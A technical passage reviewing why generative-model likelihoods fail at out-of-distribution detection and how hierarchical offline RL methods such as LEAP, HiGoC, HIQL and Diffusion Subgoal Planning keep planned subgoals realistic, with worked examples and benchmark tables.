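Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the high likelihoods to image backgrounds. In their PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels in an image, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. They found a similar effect in a model of bacterial DNA, where the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium belongs to a known class.

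A third view is that the models are wrong away from their training data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different models fit the same training set, and that there is no reason to expect any single one to be right elsewhere. If so, averaging several models should help, but Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glows and got nearly identical results. Ren and colleagues tried a score that also subtracts the variance across five models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.221 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image scores better than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.221 is worse than guessing, which would give 0.5. Five networks of the same design may share their errors, so these results don't refute the view, but they do make combining several such networks an unpromising remedy.

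### Density and typicality in 16 dimensions

Even an exact density would be a poor guide to what a distribution produces. Take the standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions, the prior that LEAP uses for its image tasks. Its log density is

$$\log p(z)=-8\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\|z\|^2,$$

which is about −14.7 at the origin and −22.7 at a norm of 4. The origin is therefore some 3,000 times as dense as a point at norm 4. Yet only about one sample in 16 million has a norm below 1, while 84% have a norm between 3 and 5. Volume accounts for the difference, since a ball of radius 4 has $4^{16}$, or about four billion, times the volume of a ball of radius 1.

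Samples fall in the typical set, the region where $-\log p$ is close to its average value, the entropy. For a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian, this region is a shell of radius $\sqrt d$. The density is high near the origin, but the volume there is negligible, so samples almost never land there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers occupy a similar region in image models. This would explain why samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers, even though the model gives the house numbers in SVHN high likelihood.

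Rejecting codes whose norm is too small, as well as those whose norm is too large, rules out the origin but constrains only the norm. For LEAP's codes, such a filter might accept norms from 3 to 5. A code's direction can still vary in 15 dimensions, and at a given norm every direction has the same density, so a planner with three subgoals keeps 45 of its 48 degrees of freedom. If the value network badly overrates the images in some direction, neither the filter nor LEAP's own penalty, which also depends only on the norm, discourages the planner from choosing them. Where the decoder ignores some of the 16 numbers, the planner can also use those to raise a short code's norm to 4 without changing the image.

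The 2019 experiments included a test of this kind, which flags images whose Glow codes lie too far from the shell. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test detected none of the MNIST batches, even with 25 images in each. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 9% of pairs of SVHN images and 35% of batches of 25. Unfamiliar images can evidently have codes of ordinary length.

### Reordering densities by changing coordinates

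Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, go further and set estimation error aside altogether. Their starting point is that the numbers describing a scene are a matter of convention. If one description can be converted into another without loss, a scene that is abnormal in the first should be abnormal in the second. Densities don't behave like that. Under an invertible map $z=f(x)$ in one dimension,

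$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

so density falls where $f$ stretches the axis and rises where $f$ compresses it.

Suppose the delivery robot spends 90% of its time in the first 5 metres of a corridor and 10% in the last 5. The density per metre is 0.18 in the first half and 0.02 in the second. We can also describe the robot's position by the brightness of a single pixel. Brightness rises from 0 to 50 over the first half, which has a window at one end, and only from 50 to 51 over the second, which is evenly lit. Each position still has its own brightness, so no information is lost. But the density per unit of brightness is $0.9/50=0.018$ in the first half and $0.1/1=0.1$ in the second. The second half now has the higher density, although the robot still spends only 10% of its time there.

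Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can give the points almost any densities. Another map makes the distribution uniform, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate any point from any other. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder until its codes follow a perfect Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which images get likely codes.

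Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely design cameras to fool a density model, but they point out that lenses, sensors and image processing also transform the data, and that nobody chose these transformations with anomaly detection in mind. A more serious limitation is their assumption that the density is positive everywhere. They mention a concurrent analysis that instead assumes normal and abnormal data don't overlap, and attributes the failures to errors in the model.

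The choice of assumption matters for goals because a smooth change of coordinates can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. An exact density would therefore exclude the robot inside the wall in any coordinates. The argument still applies in full to real places that the robot seldom visits, which have low but positive density. Models that add noise make this distinction less clear because they give every image a positive density.

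### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

The 2019 typicality test works on the likelihood of the image, for any model that can compute one. For a batch of $M$ images it calculates

$$\hat\epsilon=\Big|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\Big|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training set, and flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from resampling held-out familiar images. On Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with about 1% false alarms, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs, flagging only about 20% of batches of 150. For Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images almost coincided, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that no threshold could separate them reliably.

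An agent usually receives one goal at a time, which is the hardest case for the test because there are no other goals to average it with. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the test to single images with a stronger generative model and reported significant gains on SVHN and two artificial datasets. But a searcher can deliberately find an image that passes the test. Glow assigns 0.589 bits to uniform grey and 15.773 to random pixels. As noise gradually replaces the grey, the value has to pass through 3.386, the average for the training images. The image at that point is a grey field with some noise, but it scores as perfectly typical.

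Ren and colleagues instead compare two models. They train one on the familiar data and a second, the background model, on copies in which they have replaced some of the pixels at random, usually 10 to 20%. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Both models should capture the background about equally well, so its contribution roughly cancels. AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain on the DNA sequences was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings using other unfamiliar data, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10.

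A ratio of densities also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection, since a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But it requires specifying what the unfamiliar data look like. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) shows that several methods do this implicitly. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) corrects the likelihood by how well an image compresses, which amounts to using a ratio that treats compressible images as the unfamiliar data.

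A poor choice can make matters worse. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio is sure to beat plain likelihood only if the background model, too, gives unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared the methods on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, with these AUROC values:

| Unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity |
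|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

The ratio fixed the MNIST case but did very badly on the SVHN case, which plain likelihood had handled almost perfectly. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, so the settings may not have favoured the older ones. Even so, each column has at least one figure near or below 0.55, and a searcher needs only one such weakness to exploit.

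### Scores from diffusion models

Many recent detectors use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. These models produce much better pictures than Glow did, but likelihood alone is still unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as those from earlier models, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer failed to detect unfamiliar images.

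The latter paper explains why a better model need not be a better detector. In its example, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Detection is best when the model's centre moves towards minus infinity, because density then falls steadily as $x$ rises, but the fit is then very poor. Deliberately worsening a Gaussian mixture's fit to real features from an image classifier also improved detection.

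Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, defend likelihood as a way to detect unfamiliar images. They applied a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained encoder instead of to pixels, and likelihood then worked about as well as the best current methods. This probably works because the encoder discards much of the background that misleads a pixel model. The result broadly fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, since choosing an encoder is a way of choosing coordinates with prior knowledge. But Le Lan and Dinh warn that likelihood isn't guaranteed to work even on features that contain only relevant information.

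Other detectors use the score, which in this literature means the gradient $s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x)$. *SCOPED* (2025) looks for single inputs outside the typical set by combining the score with the curvature of the log density. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the statistic as

$$T(x)=\frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla_x s(x))}.$$

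For a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions, this is $\|z\|^2/16$, which is 1 everywhere on the shell, so on LEAP's prior it would be another filter on the norm. For real data, the support is empirical. Familiar images tend to have similar values, and unfamiliar ones tend to deviate from them.

Reconstruction error, another common choice, measures how well the diffusion model restores an image after noise has corrupted it. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report that this error can be as low for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, or lower. They add a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and gain about 6 points of AUROC on average over the strongest earlier methods. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the denoiser's output instead of likelihood and score norms, which overlapped heavily on a pair of datasets that included CIFAR-100. These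 gains were measured on fixed collections of images that nobody had optimised against the detector.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) examines whether a flow's codes look like draws from the Gaussian. A test of the individual numbers in a code can reject one made of fifteen zeros and one 4, even though its norm is typical of a Gaussian draw. But with only 16 numbers the test would have little power, and if it ignores their order, it can't distinguish a code from any rearrangement of it.

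### What follows for a filter on goals

These experiments used image collections and DNA, and no agent acted on the results, so any conclusion about goals is an inference. That inference depends on whether the filter measures the density of the image or of the latent code.

An image density model is most likely to err by giving plain pictures high likelihood. A photograph taken with a thumb over the lens could easily pass, and a planner rewarded for image likelihood could increase its reward by choosing blander subgoals. The average log-likelihood gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats. At LEAP's weight of 0.01, a gap of that size would count as much as 23 units of distance in a room 8 units wide, so the planner would gain more from a bland image than from any improvement in the route.

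LEAP avoids this problem because it never computes the density of the image. But code density isn't generally a safe alternative. In the constant-volume Glow, image density and code density differ only by a constant, so code density also ranked house numbers above photographs. With a VAE, the encoder can also assign an ordinary code to an unfamiliar goal photograph. A planner that proposes codes directly doesn't depend on the encoder, but a filter on the norm of its codes doesn't restrict their direction, so the planner can still propose codes unlike those of the training images.

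A likelihood ratio looks like the better starting point for a planner, because engineers can use the bad subgoals it proposes as the unfamiliar data for fitting the background model. Zhao and colleagues similarly train their evaluator on a generator's own proposals. The engineers would have to refit the background model whenever the planner changed, since a new planner would propose different subgoals, and the method would still have the same weakness against an adaptive adversary.

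## HiGoC and HIQL: drawing subgoals from what the offline data contain

An agent that keeps acting while it learns can correct its value function's overestimate of a subgoal by trying to reach the subgoal, failing, and training on the failure. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed before training starts, so no new experience corrects the estimate. HiGoC and HIQL address this problem by drawing subgoals from the recorded trajectories. HiGoC trains a generator on recorded transitions, and a planner searches among its outputs. HIQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded subgoals that have high estimated values, so it needs no search at run time.

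### A generator conditioned on the present state

Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Planning Through Goal-Conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted LEAP's planner to a fixed dataset and called the result HiGoC. LEAP's VAE can propose any view of the building, wherever the robot happens to be. HiGoC uses a conditional VAE, which trains on pairs of states $N$ steps apart in the same trajectory. The decoder $D$ takes the earlier state and a code $z$ and outputs the later state, so the planner can build a chain of subgoals from the present state $s$:

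$$g_1=D(s,z_1),\qquad g_{i+1}=D(g_i,z_{i+1}).$$

For a robot in a corridor, ordinary codes give views a few metres ahead or through a nearby door.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to maximise the sum of values over the legs of the chain. Each leg's value is $V_{\text{env}}+\beta V_{\text{TDM}}$. The first term predicts the task reward over the interval, and the second predicts how far short of the subgoal the agent will end, as in LEAP. Li and colleagues first require the predicted miss to be zero on every leg, then replace this constraint with a fixed weight $\beta$ so that planning takes less than 100 milliseconds. A high enough predicted reward can therefore outweigh a predicted miss.

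HiGoC also adds a term meant to penalise unlikely codes. The paper writes this term as $-\lambda\log p(z)$ in an objective that the planner maximises, which would reward unlikely codes instead. The sign is probably a mistake carried over from LEAP, whose planner minimises its loss.

Other robot systems have used conditional generators similarly. *Visuomotor Affordance Learning* (2021) samples outcomes that look achievable from the current camera image, and the robot practises reaching them. *Planning to Practice* (2022) also generates subgoals from the current situation but plans over sequences of them. A single random sample from such a generator is usually typical, whereas a planner keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value.

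### Plausible subgoals that the agent can't bring about

Suppose the delivery robot covers 5 metres per interval on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the decoder has learned to place the next subgoal $5+0.5z$ metres ahead. A code of $z=6$ gives a view 8 metres ahead. The image may accurately show a real stretch of corridor, so a filter on images would pass it, but the robot has never covered that distance in one interval. Only about one Gaussian draw in a billion exceeds 6, but the cross-entropy method can reach such codes over several rounds.

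Chaining subgoals adds another difficulty because the decoder was trained with recorded states as its first input, but from the second subgoal onwards it receives its own output instead. In a plan with seven subgoals, six of these inputs are generated, and any distortion in one can affect the next.

In traffic, the code also determines where the other cars will be, so a planner that searches over codes in effect chooses the other drivers' moves as well as its own. It might choose a future in which the car ahead has turned off the road. That future may be common in the data and have an ordinary code, but the agent can't make it happen. Li and colleagues compare two candidates. One showed a nearby car still in view and had an estimated value of 10.83. In the other, the car had vanished and the value was 5.25. This difference is encouraging, but the second image was also noisy and distorted,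 so the car's absence may not explain the lower value.

### Training with perturbed goals

HiGoC's main defence against goals outside the data is to include some in training. For each training example, the algorithm takes a recorded transition and picks a later state $s_\tau$ from the same trajectory as the goal. With probability $\eta$, it then adds random noise $\xi$ to the goal's code and decodes the result:

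$$\tilde g=D\big(E(s_\tau)+\xi,\;s_{\tau-N}\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $s_{\tau-N}$ is the state one interval before the goal. It recomputes the reward for $\tilde g$ and updates the value function and the policy. The updates use Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline algorithm that holds down the estimated values of actions the data don't contain.

No recorded trajectory reached the perturbed goal, so the distance part of the reward is negative and the estimated value falls. The planner uses the same value function and should therefore avoid such goals. The same decoder produces the perturbed goals and later generates the planner's candidates, so the perturbed goals should resemble the bad subgoals the planner is likely to evaluate.

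This protection covers only codes close to those of real states, within the range of the added noise. The planner can move well beyond that range, and the paper gives neither $\eta$ nor the size of the noise. Some perturbed goals may also be real places that the agent could have reached by another route, in which case the recorded trajectory is poor evidence that they are unreachable.

Li and colleagues tested the perturbation in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a roundabout with other traffic. They recorded one dataset from a half-trained driving policy ("medium") and another from a fully trained one ("expert"). A score of 0 matches random driving and 100 matches the policy that produced the data. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs, with subgoals 0.4 seconds apart.

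| Subgoals in plan | Medium, perturbed | Medium, unperturbed | Expert, perturbed | Expert, unperturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 ± 9.4 | 90.8 ± 6.9 | 92.8 ± 6.5 | 93.4 ± 6.9 |
| 3 | 93.7 ± 10.1 | 91.2 ± 9.8 | 94.2 ± 6.8 | 93.7 ± 7.3 |
| 5 | 96.2 ± 13.5 | 95.5 ± 14.7 | 97.9 ± 8.1 | 94.6 ± 8.1 |
| 7 | 99.4 ± 12.9 | 93.1 ± 13.3 | 98.4 ± 9.4 | 95.3 ± 10.5 |

Perturbation helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by 2.3 points on average across all eight. The authors take this as evidence that perturbation makes the system more robust, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap is 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 8 given five runs on each side. The number of subgoals affects only the planner, so the four rows for a dataset may come from the same trained networks and can't count as four independent tests. The driving score also doesn't measure how often the planner chose a bad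 subgoal, which is what the perturbation should change.

The evidence for the hierarchy is clearer. CQL without a planner scored 88.7 and 90.5 on the two datasets, below every HiGoC variant, including those without perturbation. The gap was much larger in the whole simulated town. With expert data, HiGoC scored 61.6 and collided in 23% of episodes, while CQL scored 37.4 and collided in 36%. IRIS, another hierarchical offline method, scored 48.2 and collided in 33%. Replacing the conditional VAE with an ordinary one lowered HiGoC's score to 57.4, and the surrounding cars almost disappeared from the subgoal images.

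Most of the remaining collisions were with the back of the car in front. Li and colleagues explain that the images show speed only through faded traces of earlier positions, and that encoding the images loses more of this information. A subgoal can therefore be typical of the data and still lack the information about speed that matters most for safety.

Longer plans sometimes lowered the score. With subgoals 2 seconds apart, it fell on the medium data from 98.4 with one subgoal to 92.7 with seven. The authors attribute this to value estimates that become less accurate further ahead. A planner that exploits errors in the value function would produce the same pattern, since a longer plan gives it more codes to adjust. Comparing each chosen plan's predicted value with the reward it earned would help distinguish the two explanations.

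HiGoC also did well in AntMaze, a set of simulated mazes for a four-legged robot. It scored 69.1 and 67.3 on the two datasets for the large maze, while CQL scored 15.8 and 14.9. OPAL, an offline method that learns reusable skills, did slightly better than HiGoC on the two datasets for which it had published results.

### Reweighting recorded states

Chane-Sane and colleagues had earlier found a way to choose subgoals without generating candidates at all. To keep out impossible states, they limit how far the subgoal distribution may depart from the distribution of recorded states. For a fixed present state and final goal, let $p(w)$ be the distribution of recorded states and $A(w)$ the advantage of subgoal $w$, meaning how much lower its cost (the estimated length of the longer leg) is than the current average. With a price $\lambda$ on departures from $p$, the problem is to choose a distribution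 $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[A(w)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

To solve it, define

$$q^*(w)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(w)\,e^{A(w)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives $A=\lambda\log(q^*/p)+\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$, so $q^*$ is the solution. This solution multiplies the frequency of each recorded state by a weight that depends on the state's advantage. A state with zero frequency therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its estimated advantage. The picture of the robot inside the wall had a cost of 25, compared with 40 for the real midpoint. With $\lambda=5$, its weight would be about 20 times the midpoint's ($e^{3}$), but its probability is zero because the dataset doesn't contain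 it.

A network $\pi_\psi$ then has to imitate $q^*$. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\|\pi_\psi)$ is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\tfrac{1}{Z}\,e^{A(w)/\lambda}\,\log\pi_\psi(w\mid s,g)\Big].$$

This is weighted maximum-likelihood training. The algorithm samples from $p$ by drawing recorded states at random and never needs the density $p(w)$, so it avoids the unreliable likelihoods that generative models assign to images. It also computes candidate values only at recorded states, so the value function's errors on impossible images can't affect the search.

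Errors on recorded states still matter. A strict limit on the divergence would partly contain them. With a limit of 1 nat, a group of states that makes up one in a thousand of the data could receive at most about 22% of the probability. But the practical algorithm fixes $\lambda$ instead of the limit. Suppose one recorded state in 10,000 has an advantage that is 50 steps too high, and the others have advantages near zero. At $\lambda=5$, its weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it receives roughly two thirds of the probability, so the solution stays within the support but depends mainly on one bad estimate.

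Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the regularisation with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. Without it, the predicted subgoals were far from the midpoints of a reference route, and the robot failed to solve the maze. This is good evidence that the regularisation matters, though the setting wasn't offline, because the robot kept collecting experience. The method also used subgoals only to train the policy, which then ran without them.

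### HIQL's two policies

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, applied weighted regression to offline data and kept the subgoals at run time. A high-level policy $\pi^h$ proposes a state to reach about $k$ steps from now, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. The high-level policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta\,(V(s_{t+k},g)-V(s_t,g))}\,\log\pi^h(s_{t+k}\mid s_t,g)\Big],$$

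where $s_t$ and $s_{t+k}$ come from the same trajectory. Here $\beta$ is a temperature parameter that plays the part of $1/\lambda$ (it has nothing to do with HiGoC's $\beta$). Chane-Sane and colleagues weight states drawn from anywhere in the data, while HIQL weights states that a recorded trajectory reached $k$ steps later. HIQL's examples therefore carry some evidence of reachability, much as HiGoC's conditional VAE uses recorded transitions where LEAP's prior uses single states.

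The value function learns from pairs of consecutive recorded states. Its loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes it towards the best outcome seen in the data without scoring any unrecorded action. Park and colleagues warn that this is too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance. If the store room door is open only on some days, the value estimates can be as high as if the robot had chosen those days. HiGoC's planner is similarly optimistic when it picks a future in which other cars have moved out of the way.

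Using two levels helps because the value estimates are noisy. In Park and colleagues' model, a robot on a line is 100 steps from its goal, and its estimate of each distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of that distance. If the robot chooses its next step by comparing the two neighbouring positions, it steps the wrong way 44% of the time, because their true distances to the goal differ by only 2 steps and the errors are around 10. If it first chooses a subgoal 10 steps away and then a step towards that subgoal, each choice is wrong about 8% of the time, and the resulting step is wrong about 15% of the time.

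In the model, errors at different states are independent. A real network tends to make similar errors at neighbouring states, and these partly cancel when the robot compares the states' values, so 44% is probably too pessimistic. But the trend does appear in practice. In mazes that agents saw as images, Park and colleagues found that values became noisier with distance. For distant goals in the training mazes, HIQL chose the correct action 56.8% of the time, against 49.3% for a policy without subgoals.

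Comparing HIQL with plain imitation gives some idea of what the weights contribute. A hierarchical baseline that copied recorded subgoals without using values scored 63.9 and 64.7 on the two large AntMaze datasets, while HIQL scored 88.2 and 86.1. On one of the two larger "ultra" datasets, the scores were nearly equal, at 39.2 for HIQL and 38.2 for imitation. HIQL also scored well above HiGoC in the large maze, but this doesn't establish that regression chooses better subgoals than a planner, because the two papers used different low-level algorithms and ran separate experiments.

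### How the network leaves the support

The derivation guarantees that $q^*$ stays in the support, but the agent acts on the network's approximation of $q^*$. In continuous data, an exact state usually occurs only once, with a single successor $k$ steps later. The network therefore has to learn which subgoal to choose by smoothing over similar states, which can produce a subgoal that isn't in the data.

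Suppose that 60% of the weighted trajectories pass 2 metres to the left of a lift shaft and 40% pass 2 metres to the right. The best-fitting Gaussian is centred 0.4 metres left of the middle, inside the shaft. Chane-Sane and colleagues use a Laplace distribution, whose best-fitting centre is the median, which here is the position on the left that trajectories pass through. But with several coordinates, the centre is the median of each coordinate taken separately. For three equally weighted places at (0, 4), (4, 0) and (5, 5), the centre is (4, 4), where no trajectory went.

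HIQL's usual form has another gap, which is that its high-level policy may output a subgoal at run time that doesn't correspond to any state. To avoid predicting whole images, the policy outputs a short code $\phi(s_{t+k})$ taken from a layer inside the value function. No decoder turns this code into a picture, so an image filter can't be used to check it, and the low-level policy acts on it unchecked.

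In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) plotted the subgoals of a HIQL variant that predicts states directly, and some fell inside walls. They blame noisy values, but one of their experiments suggests that smoothing may also be responsible. They trained two generators to imitate recorded subgoals without value weights, one by plain maximum likelihood and the other with a flow model, which can represent several separate routes. In a giant AntMaze, success was 14.8% with the plain generator and 43.8% with the flow model. Since neither generator used values, value noise in the choice of subgoals can't explain this difference. In the medium and large mazes, however, the two performed almost equally.

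### Diffusion Subgoal Planning and noisy values

Diffusion Subgoal Planning, or DSP, keeps HIQL's low-level policy but removes the learned value function from the choice of subgoals. Its generator starts from random noise and moves it in 20 small steps towards a subgoal, following a learned velocity $v$. Training teaches the network both where recorded trajectories go from $s$ and where they go when they later reach $g$. At run time, DSP combines the two velocities:

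$$\hat v=v(w\mid s)+\omega\,\big[v(w\mid s,g)-v(w\mid s)\big].$$

The guidance strength $\omega$ sets how strongly the final goal influences the subgoal. Under an approximation that Zhang and colleagues state openly, the probability of each subgoal is then proportional to

$$p(w\mid s)\;r(w)^{\omega},\qquad\text{where}\quad r(w)=\frac{p(w\mid s,g)}{p(w\mid s)}.$$

Like $q^*$, this is a data distribution multiplied by a weight. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how much more often trajectories go on to $g$ after passing through $w$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this ratio equals a ratio of values under the policy that collected the data. DSP therefore still relies on a kind of value, though one implicit in the recorded trajectories.

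They analyse DSP with the same robot on a line. As the final goal gets further away relative to the subgoal interval, HIQL's choice of direction approaches a coin toss. DSP does better exactly when its generator picks the wrong direction less often than HIQL's value comparison does. That is close to a restatement of what "better" means here, and the authors point out that the generator's error may itself grow with distance. The benchmark results on the three giant mazes are more informative:

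| Success rate (%) | HIQL | OTA | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 5.0 | 69.4 | 43.4 |
| Four-legged robot | 58.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Humanoid robot | 5.0 | 81.4 | 66.0 |

DSP scores far higher than HIQL in two of the three mazes, which fits the claim that noisy values mislead the choice of subgoals. But OTA, which keeps value-based selection and trains a second value function for longer time steps, beats DSP in the same two mazes. Improving the values therefore seems to help at least as much as removing them from subgoal selection. The experiments don't include a flow model trained with HIQL's weights, so it's unclear how much of DSP's gain over HIQL comes from the more flexible generator.

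Learned values have an advantage when a task requires joining pieces of different trajectories, because training passes information about the goal from one piece to another. On a large AntMaze dataset made of short fragments, HIQL succeeded 63.6% of the time and DSP 51.8%. But DSP did better on some other fragmented datasets, including the giant humanoid maze, where it succeeded 35.2% of the time and HIQL 1.8%.

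Removing data also hurt DSP badly. With a tenth of the trajectories from the large AntMaze, DSP's success rate fell from 92.0% to 52.8%, and HIQL's fell from 87.8% to 19.4%. The remaining data still covered 85% of the small squares of floor visited in the full set, but contained far fewer examples of how to get from one place to another.

### Increasing the pressure

HiGoC's experiments test only its own planner, so they provide little evidence about a more thorough search. A hard limit on each code would help, but the limit would have to apply to the whole plan. In the corridor example, a limit of 3 allows a subgoal up to 6.5 metres ahead, so a plan of seven subgoals at that limit covers 45.5 metres. Seven typical intervals cover 35 metres on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 metres if the intervals are independent. The plan is therefore almost 8 standard deviations above the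 mean, even though each leg is within the limit. Summing the penalties over the legs, as LEAP does, at least penalises the plan for every unusual leg.

In DSP, the guidance strength controls how hard the system pushes towards the goal. Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping the trained networks fixed. They measured how many subgoals were valid states, how many the low-level policy reached in the allotted steps, and how often the agent completed the task. Scene-Play is a task in which a robot arm handles drawers, windows and other objects.

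| Task | $\omega$ | Valid subgoals (%) | Valid and reached (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant AntMaze | 1 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 46.0 |
| Giant AntMaze | 3 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Giant AntMaze | 5 | 98.8 | 51.6 | 56.4 |
| Giant AntMaze | 10 | 96.9 | 40.6 | 27.0 |
| Scene-Play | 1 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 35.6 |
| Scene-Play | 3 | 96.5 | 90.7 | 50.4 |
| Scene-Play | 5 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 62.6 |
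| Scene-Play | 10 | 84.4 | 45.3 | 35.2 |

Some pressure is useful. In the maze, success rose by 23 points between $\omega=1$ and $\omega=3$ even though the robot reached fewer of its subgoals, presumably because they lay in a more useful direction. At $\omega=10$ the system broke down, although 96.9% of its subgoals in the maze were still valid. The robot missed 59.4% of its subgoals there, and a perfect validity filter would have caught only about one in twenty of those failures, compared with nearly three in ten in Scene-Play.

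HIQL has no such control at run time. The strength of selection is fixed during training by $\beta$, and a single pass through a network then produces the subgoal, so there is no planner to exploit errors in the value function. This reduces performance. Suppose three equally common subgoals have costs of 40, 45 and 60. At $\lambda=5$, weighted regression chooses them 72%, 27% and 1% of the time, while a planner with accurate values would always choose the first. Regression also gives no weight to a shortcut that is missing from the data. A planner with a good decoder might propose it, but there would be no way to tell from the data whether it was passable.

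Removing the planner doesn't stop a person from searching for a harmful final goal. The argument that weighted regression keeps subgoals within the support of the data covers the states and goals used in training, but a user can supply a different goal. Ordinary unfamiliar goals seem manageable. When Park and colleagues trained HIQL on 500 mazes and tested it on new ones, success fell from 82.5% to 64.5%. With 1,000 training mazes, it fell only from 87.0% to 78.2%. An attacker with access to the networks could do much more damage by searching for a goal image that makes the high-level policy output a chosen code. HIQL doesn't check the value of that code before acting on it, whereas a planner would at least have to find a route that scored well.

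## GOAT and Actionable Models: what conservatism does to unseen goals

A filter that rejects every unfamiliar goal will also reject good ones, such as a photograph of a newly opened meeting room. Conservative training can cause a similar problem without a filter, because an agent that learns low values for anything absent from the data may fail at goals it could have reached. But in experiments with real robot arms, conservative training turned a policy that never succeeded into one that usually did. That result can be reconciled with a later benchmark, in which conservative methods reached fewer unseen goals than methods that imitate the best recorded actions.

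### Actionable Models and artificial failures

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) trained robot arms to reach goals given as camera images, using only recorded data. Its value function $Q(s,a,g)$ estimates the probability of ending at $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, discounted for delay, and the policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. Hindsight relabelling produces the training examples by taking each goal from a random later point in the same trajectory.

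All of these examples are successes. A network that output 1 for every action would fit them perfectly, and the robot would then have no basis for choosing. An offline agent can't collect failures by practising, so Chebotar and colleagues add artificial ones. For each recorded example, the algorithm samples another action $\tilde a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,\tilde a,g)}$ and pushes its value towards zero. The loss is

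$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a,g)-y\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\exp(Q)}\big[Q(s,\tilde a,g)^2\big]\Big],$$

where the target $y$ is 1 if the action reaches $g$, and otherwise $\gamma$ times the value at the next state. The exponential favours actions that currently look good, which are the ones the policy might wrongly choose. The preference is mild if $Q$ is a probability, since an action with $Q=1$ is then only about 2.7 times as likely to come up as one with $Q=0$.

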